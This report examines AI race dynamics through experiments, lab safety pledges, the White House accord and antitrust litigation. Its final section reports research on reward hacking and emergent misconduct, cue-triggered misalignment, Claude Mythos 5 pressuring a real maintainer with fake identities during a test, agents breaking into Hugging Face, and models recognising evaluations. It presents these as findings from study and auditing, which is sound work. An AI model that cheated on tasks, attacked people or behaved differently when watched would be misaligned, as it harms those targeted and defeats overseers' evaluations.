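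The researchers added the 10 percent races later, after many players in the first races had not behaved as the original model predicted. Safe play was 8 points lower in the new races, but about 69 percent of the players in them came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent races. Once the analysis accounts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the effect of the risk level is too small to distinguish from chance.

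The rival's last move was a better predictor. In an exploratory analysis of players who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. In Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, which allows some pairs to be less safe than others throughout, the figure is about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway.

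The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one further ahead was less likely to play unsafe next, but this result is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just played unsafe, the analysis estimates that leaders were slightly more likely to do so again.

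The experiment gives reason to doubt the sharp thresholds in many of the models above, where behaviour changes abruptly once the risk passes a certain level. Players' behaviour barely changed as the maximum risk rose from 10 to 90 percent. The evolutionary model of this race fits the data best when payoffs have almost no influence on which strategies players copy, which means that people's choices were noisy.

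### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham and colleagues repeated the race with language models instead of people. They compared seven models: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. Several are small and cheap, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

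The table gives the share of safe choices at each maximum risk for the five models with a published breakdown. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with four strategies | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| People | 36% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-5-nano | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 42% | 50% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 28% | 46% |
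| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 29% | 37% |

None of these models follows the equilibrium. The Gemini models become safer only gradually as the risk rises, while GPT-5-nano is cautious at every level. Claude Opus 5 comes closest to a sharp switch, playing unsafe in nearly every round at 10 percent risk and almost never at high risk. It averaged 33 percent unsafe play over the first five rounds, which implies that it had already switched to safe play at 60 percent risk, where the equilibrium is still to play unsafe. At that risk, two copies that play safe earn more than twice as much as two that follow the equilibrium.

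GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe 54 percent of the time in the first five rounds, close to the 56 percent for people, but different factors drove their choices. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move from the state of the race. The rival's previous move carried 48 percent of the weight in predictions for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, for which no other factor dominated. Of the seven models, only Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in this respect, although it played unsafe 22 percent of the time.

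Each model also used a narrower range of strategies than people did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the human players into four types, 39 percent were cautious starters and 50 percent started aggressively and then tended to match their rival. The rest mostly tried to catch up or stuck to one kind of move. By the same criteria, 99 percent of GPT-5-nano's runs were cautious starts, and none of the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite runs were.

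This comparison is a little unfair to the models because sixty runs of one model are more like sixty games by one person than like games by sixty people. Average unsafe play varies widely across the seven models, from 17 to 83 percent. A simulation in which one model plays every lab will therefore mostly reproduce that model's tendencies.

Those habits are also easy to change. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt that described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to their play, so the sentence seems to act as an instruction to the model rather than give it a personality.

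It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. Larger models would probably do better, but they would need the same test before anyone could treat their moves as strategic choices.

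### More than two companies

The races with three, four and five companies used only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Adding companies therefore did not steadily reduce safety, contrary to what the evolutionary models would suggest.

Adding companies also changed the payoffs and made the prompts longer. The companies split a fixed income each round, so when all of them play safe, each gains 1 unit per round in a group of two but loses 0.2 in a group of five. With only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, these results are too limited to support or contradict the theory.

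Without a description of the executive, GPT-5-nano did show the pattern in the title of the human study, playing unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the executive was described as bold, it played unsafe more often when leading than when last, perhaps because companies take the lead by playing unsafe.

### Dilemmas written as stories

The benchmark by Cobben and colleagues describes in words the stakes that a race measured in steps and units mostly leaves out. A language model matched AI risks to standard games and wrote a scenario for each match, with roles, actions and payoffs between −10 and 10. It then graded the scenarios for realism and for fit with the intended game, and 1,535 of 1,816 passed. In one, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice.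 As a check, two people sorted 30 scenarios into game types from the text alone and agreed on 26.

Fifteen models each played the scenarios once against a copy of themselves. On average, they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 percent of cases. They did so in 47 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, 57 percent of stag hunts and 77 percent of games of chicken, where each side wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither does.

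Whether the models played a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt mattered surprisingly little, although the difference is fundamental in theory. Some models even did better in the prisoner's dilemma, the reverse of what theory suggests. GPT-5.2 reached the best joint outcome in 59 percent of prisoner's dilemmas but only 31 percent of stag hunts. Results varied far more between models. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated with its copy 98 percent of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2 percent of the time.

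Much of the models' cooperation depended on the story used to present the game. Adding the numerical payoffs to the text lowered the share of best joint outcomes in prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken by about 11 percentage points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium action in 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. With the story included, the models may have been responding to harms that the payoffs leave out, such as deaths in a war, or they may have recognised what a responsible answer looks like. A search of their written reasoning found signs that they suspected a test in only 0.34 percent of cases, but they could have suspected one without writing it down.

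*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used abstract games and told each of six models to maximise its own points. The five newer models almost always defected in one-shot dilemmas, while GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. Together, the two benchmarks suggest that current models follow the standard theory when the task looks like a game and the goal is their own score, but often depart from it when the task looks like a real decision.

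### Messages, contracts and fines

Tewolde and colleagues also tested rule changes that can each, in theory, support full cooperation. In the table, 0 percent means everyone defects and 100 percent means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which users keep switching to the models that earn the most.

| Change to the game | Mixed group of models | After users switch |
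|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners who can see past play | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator who acts for those who delegate | 70% | 100% |
| Binding payments that depend on actions | 80% | 100% |

The mediator can cooperate on behalf of its clients only when everyone has delegated to it, so it resembles the pledge to pace only if the other lab has signed. The experiment's software enforces both the mediation and the payments, so the result for repeated play is probably the most relevant to labs.

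Cobben and colleagues tried five similar changes but found a different ranking. A mediator who recommended an action to each side raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. The prompt told the models that an arrangement was in place rather than having them negotiate one, and training to follow instructions may have made them more likely to follow a mediator's advice. Contracts and messages made outcomes worse in games of chicken. Models often held firm when told that the other side would give way, and the share of cases in which both held firm rose from 6 percent to 38 percent with contracts and 26 percent with messages.

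Talk without enforcement has had mixed results in other experiments too. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models decide in each period whether to attack, and the first attack ends the game. Early war remained common even when the models could exchange public messages. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises when it serves their interests.

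Fines are harder to judge from existing experiments. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, language models play a developer, a regulator and a user. If the user adopts the product and the regulator enforces the rules, a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns 2.5 after a fine. Enforcement lowers the regulator's payoff, as it did for the monitors in the norms game. Letting users see the regulator's record encouraged trust and safe development in one-shot games between copies of GPT-4o, but trust stayed low between copies of Mistral Large. Both models are now old, and results that differ between them are a poor guide to how human regulators would behave.

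### From players to boards

People who play executives in a richer game do behave more like the labs in the models. Since 2019, a group of academics has run Intelligence Rising, a board game in which participants play government leaders and heads of AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers warned that a race between the companies generally emerges, and that companies stress safety to governments but often give it lower priority internally. Unlike the online race, the game lets players negotiate and mislead each other. But it has no control group, and people playing a game about an AI race may expect to race.

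A real board would also be making its decision with colleagues, investors and regulators watching, which could make it more or less careful than the volunteers. The experiments don't show which. They also leave out the hardest part of the decision, which is estimating the risk. Domingos and Han displayed each player's risk of a setback on the screen for both players to see. Real labs would each have to estimate the danger of their own systems, and they could disagree about it even with the same evidence.

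## Real pledges and accords among AI developers

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework that set in advance the level of risk it considered intolerable and explained how it would stay below that level. If it could not do so for a model, it would not develop or deploy that model.

Modeled as a game, the Seoul commitments leave most of the decisions to the companies. Each company sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and decides whether it has crossed the line. Rivals can see whether a framework exists, but they see only the test results that the company chooses to publish. The commitments set no penalty for a breach, including publishing a framework late. Companies had until a summit in Paris in February 2025 to publish theirs. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had produced only a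 draft by then. It promised a final version within three months and published it in August.

### Frameworks that mention rivals

The frameworks tie precautions to capability. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which adds safeguards as models reach set thresholds. Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* reports that OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the "critical" tier of its Preparedness Framework until it can build better controls.

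Some of these promises depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under the February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

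Anthropic loosened its policy more openly. In 2023 it committed to pausing the training of more powerful models whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that stopping alone while less careful competitors carried on would not make the world safer.

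OpenAI's clause resembles the trigger strategies in repeated games, in which a lab stays careful until its rival stops being careful. It is a weak deterrent because OpenAI "may" respond but does not have to, and the conditions on its response limit how much a careless rival could lose. The clause also takes effect only when the rival releases a system, which may come after months of secret work.

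Anthropic's remaining promise fits the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which only the leader's capability creates danger and a follower's pause achieves nothing. But the promise depends on what Anthropic believes about its position. If two labs with the same policy were close in capability, each could sincerely think the other was ahead, and neither would have to slow down.

The labs have also kept some promises. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them. It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promises in 2026. In July it disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold, but OpenAI did not confirm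 this at the time.

According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI paused training on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little more than two weeks, and in September its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. This looks like the promised pause, but outsiders cannot tell whether the framework caused it. OpenAI's agents had just hacked another business, so the company had plenty of other reasons to stop and repair them.

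An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), would have taken the decision to pause away from the company concerned. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause, and the other developers would pause related work too. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A shared pause would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of admitting a failure. But it would also let each lab stop its rivals by reporting a failure of its own, so the labs would need an outside judge of the tests.

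### A request for brakes

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, on 28 July 2026, employees of several labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, according to Notebookcheck. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

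*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the first day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. They included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

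Support was uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces an early count that compares signatures with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The low shares are weak evidence of what the rest of the staff think, since most may never have been asked. xAI's absence, which Mowshowitz calls conspicuous, matters more, because a single frontier lab outside an agreement can undo it.

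The statement binds nobody, so no lab can breach it or be penalized under it. Its value would lie in changing what the labs expect of each other. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as the classic prisoner's dilemma. It fits a stag hunt equally well, because the signatories didn't say what a lab would do if it were sure that its rivals would hold back. Asking for a rule that binds everyone makes sense in either game.

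### Support for pacing and commitments to it

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and argued that the labs must slow the growth of capabilities now. His first reason was that AI was speeding up the development of the next generation of AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard models and letting outside evaluators confirm that this had been done, which does not require training to stop.

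His plan had three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Other heads of AI companies responded within a day or so:

| Executive | View of pacing | Commitment made at the time |
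|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Capability growth must slow | Embedded evaluators |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed | Embedded evaluators |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Wrote "Dario is right" | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Right direction, details need work | None |

All four supported pacing AI development in some form, but none committed to a specific speed. Rivals could later check whether Anthropic and OpenAI had given evaluators access, but not whether either company was pacing its development, because no one had specified what speed would be too fast.

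Public agreement could still matter in a stag hunt, where a lab does better by pacing if it trusts its rival enough to do the same. In the two-lab example, a few friendly words from competitors might create enough trust if the risk of disaster is 50 percent. At 30 percent, a lab needs far more confidence than a three-word post is likely to give it.

However, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, Outlook India reports. Withholding releases protects the public from misuse, but if research continues at full speed, it also keeps models hidden inside labs for longer, which makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

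Evaluators could shorten that period, depending on what they are allowed to disclose. Fudenberg and Koh propose that evaluators track a lab's internal progress. Amodei's evaluators would check that the lab follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models and training processes. They would see how fast capabilities were growing, but rivals would learn this only if the evaluators were allowed to tell them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

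The first lab to commit itself needs some reason to expect others to follow, and Amodei finds one in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He finds that after a few such messages, the other companies take much more interest in the practice. In a model, this would lower the payoff from carelessness, because a careless lab would lose researchers. On the day Amodei announced the evaluators, Altman promised to copy them, which is at least consistent with the idea, although accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

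Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the bargain is good. A lab has the most influence over others when it is ahead, so the strategy gives it a reason to race for the lead. Its rivals may copy the racing along with the safety practices. Recruits may also praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field but thinks the company's record justifies the strategy.

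### The White House accord

The most formal promise came on 29 September 2026, when senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign.

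The one-page accord asks each company for four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

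Under the institutional grammar, these commitments are norms because they have no "or else", meaning no stated penalty for breaking them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The closest thing to a threat in the accord is a statement that it may make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations later.

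The accord also gives the companies little new information about each other. Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditors' findings go to a committee of the audited company's board. None of the four layers requires the company to share them with rivals, the government or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor and no single test method, so even published results would be hard to compare. The companies will meet regularly to set standards, which could make the results comparable.

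None of the layers limits speed. If audits lower each lab's payoff by 0.2 in the first two-lab table, whether it races or paces, a lab still gains exactly 1 by racing, so Gan expects no slowdown from the accord. The accord could slow a hasty lab only through the duty to fix what the auditors find. Racing would stop being worthwhile if it produced so many faults that repairs lowered a lab's payoff by over 1 more than they would lower a careful lab's. But the accord sets no deadline for repairs and does not require a lab to stop training until it has made them.

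Developers probably joined the accord partly because it requires little of them, as with the climate treaties that Barrett studied. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised 17 days earlier to have evaluators with employee-like access, so the accord's external audit added little to their commitments, though it may have added more for Meta and xAI. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

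### When slowing together looks like collusion

An agreement on speed, unlike audits, could violate US antitrust law, the obstacle Felstead raised. Companies that reach the same decision independently do not break that law, so a court has to establish whether they agreed.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, SpaceXAI. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that they claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed the essay. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* dates the start of the alleged coordination to the July statement.

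The plaintiffs accept that AI development may need to slow down for safety, but they object to competitors deciding this among themselves. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. If the public posts are the main evidence of an agreement, that evidence looks weak, since two of the four executives promised nothing and none named a limit. The lawsuit could still discourage the labs from naming one.

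Economists explain cartels with the same repeated games that could sustain pacing. Each firm restricts its output while it sees the others doing so, and stops if one cheats. A precise limit and mutual inspection would make a pacing agreement more likely to last, but also make it look more like a cartel and easier to prove in court. The safest options for a lab that wants to limit its legal risk are vague statements of support and promises that do not depend on what its rivals do. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, neither gives a rival any reason to slow down.

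Amodei had already written that the government did not need to take part in talks between labs, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied the next day that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start building public confidence in its safety. The two positions are compatible because a lab can invite evaluators in without permission, and such audits do not restrict what it sells. The waiver matters for the second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies would jointly limit the rate of progress.

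Officials disagree about whether the labs should coordinate to slow down. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (3 September 2026), state lawmakers urged the labs to coordinate on pacing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown and said that whoever wins AI wins. Even if regulators tolerated an agreement to slow down, private customers could still sue, and private customers brought the September case.

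A law avoids the problem because companies can follow the same limit without agreeing on it with each other. On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing their own successors without human limits), and pacing the frontier. The speed limits would come closest to the common rule in Gan's model. Anthropic has taken what Amodei calls first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hopes to formalise them over time. Until it does, or a legislature acts, Anthropic can reverse these steps without breaking an agreement.

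Such a law would not bind Chinese developers. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he wants to keep restrictions on chip exports. The American labs could then slow down only as far as their lead allowed, like the leader in Armstrong's race. Chinese state media took the proposal as an attempt to hold China back, which is a poor start for the third step. China Daily compared the proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

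### How far the record supports the models

The labs' promises roughly match what the models predict. Labs have promised audits, which are a small burden and let them keep the gains from moving fast. When they have promised to hold back, they have often made the promise conditional on their rivals or their own position. Basu notes that OpenAI launched a set of more autonomous products on the day of the accord and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. That fits Gan's prediction, but OpenAI must have planned the launch long before the signing, so it is weak evidence about the accord's effect.

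The Hugging Face incident is more directly relevant to the game-theoretic models. One of the systems involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. It did damage even though rivals could not have seen it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress matters only because it gives a cheater a head start. The hidden prototype was itself dangerous, which makes the case for outside access during training stronger than their calculation suggests.

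Some of the developers' actions do not fit a simple race. OpenAI paused the training of its best model for two weeks without any promise from its rivals to do the same. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because of the cybersecurity threat it posed. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which might reduce the pressure from investors. These moves are compatible with self-interest, since a lab suffers part of the harm from its own accidents. OpenAI's pause was also short, and restricting a release need not slow research.

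It is nearly impossible to tell whether the pledges caused any of this. The July statement, Amodei's two essays, the lawsuit and the accord all fell within about four months, just after an alarming security breach. The government was also intervening. Nolan reports that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of another. A lab that moved more slowly in those months might have been responding to any of these events. There is no comparable group of frontier labs that signed nothing, and the labs that signed may have promised only what they already intended to do.

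Two months is also too short to test the accord. Its audits may take longer than that to set up, and the companies can still decide what the auditors will measure. The conditional clauses could provide better evidence. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement before the company lowers its safeguards in response to a rival, so using the clause would at least leave a record of what the rival did and how OpenAI responded.

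## Tests of how safety rules change trained models

An auditor can check whether a developer used a required training method, but the method is useful only if it makes the model behave better. The same method can affect two models differently, so a developer may comply without producing the intended behaviour in tests. Good behaviour in tests may also not carry over to deployment, and a result for today's model may not hold for its successor. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on all three problems.

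### Permission to cheat

Much of this research concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Developers train models partly by rewarding results that a program can check, such as code that passes a set of tests. A model that passes the tests without solving the problem gets the same reward, so training reinforces the cheating.

In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the wider misconduct did not appear. One explanation is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to see itself as a rule-breaker.

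Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) repeated the experiment with Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that cheating was rewarded. They then scored its general conduct on ten measures, most of them from conversations run by an AI auditor. Five runs without a remedy ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Models trained with the reassuring prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

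Jose and Stastny also tried to deliver the same message in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find flaws, then ran the coding tasks without the prompt. If this had worked, developers could have protected a model once, before later training that they might not fully control.

When questioned, the model seemed to have accepted the message. It defended the view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But its misconduct spread further than before, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs. All four scored worse than all five runs without a remedy. If the documents made no difference, this split would occur by chance once in 126 times. An auditor who had confirmed that the training took place and interviewed the model would have concluded that the remedy worked.

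Documents can steer later training in other cases. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences. After the model trained on them learned to cheat, it judged actions by their consequences more often when answering moral questions. Learning to cheat without the documents had not caused this change. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents could create a new association but could not override the existing one between cheating and misconduct. The model presumably learned that association from the far larger body of text in its initial training. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a large developer could use much more text, which might override the existing association.

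Inoculation prompting does not work reliably on every model either. Jose and Stastny cite a replication at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The replication found no measurable benefit on the models it used. If an agreement required the prompt, every lab could comply but only some would end up with safer models.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

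A remedy can also appear to work because the tests are too general. Extra training on code with hidden security flaws makes OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. One proposed remedy is to mix ordinary helpful answers into the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment*, and it seemed to work on standard questions. But the harmful answers came back when the researchers asked for replies laid out like code, which resembled the training data.

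| Model | Flawed code in the mixture | Harmful answers, standard questions | Harmful answers, with the coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

If 0.4 percent of answers are harmful and each answer is independent, an auditor who asks the GPT-4o model 100 standard questions has a 67 percent chance of seeing no harmful answers. With the cue, that chance would be less than 1 percent after only 20 questions.

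The cue that triggers harmful answers can look innocuous. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a dataset in which a fifth of the examples were harmful fish recipes and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no harmful answers to standard questions and did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful.

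Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with two other remedies. Some models trained on flawed code still gave harmful responses to code-related cues after further training on as many as 10,000 examples of good conduct. After inoculation prompting, instructions similar in form to the original prompt could bring the misconduct back, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples with written reasoning, which is closer to how labs train. The remedies are still worth using because they made harmful answers rarer even when the cue was present.

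These results strengthen the case for evaluators who work inside a lab, because knowing what a model was trained on lets them design tests based on it. An outsider with access only to the finished model has to guess which cue to test.

### A warning that made no difference

A rule can also be an instruction or warning given to a finished model. AISI had an unplanned chance to study such a rule after a cybersecurity test in July 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model tried unsuccessfully to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

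In October, AISI replayed the episode from partway through. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people despite warnings*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far and repeatedly edited that summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. When the researchers instead asked the model whether going ahead would be harmful, it often answered yes.

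The model often reasoned that the target was simulated, despite evidence that it was real. AISI never saw the model wrongly argue that a simulated target was real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning because the model's errors favoured finishing the task. A policy that requires models to know the rules, or to state them correctly, would not have prevented the attack.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the same situation, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Replays that begin in the middle measure whether a model abandons a course it has already taken, so the 83 percent does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack someone in ordinary use. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that accompany its general releases, and says they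 would have flagged this behaviour. AISI studied only cybersecurity tests and cautions that a model's written reasoning cannot establish exactly what drove its actions.

### How much cheating rates differ

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published a tracker of its own safety tests. The tracker measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios where an AI agent could cheat on a task.

| Model | Company | Cheating rate |
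|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate in the table is about 78 times the lowest. The ranking also depends on the hazard. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed, with attacks succeeding 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time. Google has both the highest cheating rate in the table and the best results against hidden instructions, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how the model will behave.

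The low rates at the top of the table suggest that developers can train capable models that rarely cheat. It is unclear which measure is responsible, because the models also differ in size, age and many other ways. A model that cheats in 0.8 percent of cases still has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 similar situations. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, wants rates very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day.

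AISI found cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, CyberScoop reports, and the researchers attributed the tendency to how developers train and align their models. The capability thresholds in the labs' frameworks make sense as a limit on how much damage a model could do, but they do not show whether the model is inclined to do it.

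### From tests to deployment

Every result so far comes from a test or a replay of one. A model that detects a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, which limits what any audit can establish, including the audits requested in the White House accord.

Models do not always mention when they notice that they are being tested. Anthropic developed a tool with two components trained together. One turns a model's internal activity into text, and the other reconstructs the activity from that text. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text must have captured much of the original information. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes the tool's use on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model could have used blackmail to avoid being shut down. It refused on ethical grounds, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the text translated from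 its internal activity included descriptions of a constructed scenario and a safety evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected recognition of a test more than 5 percent of the time, though in most of them the model almost never mentioned it.

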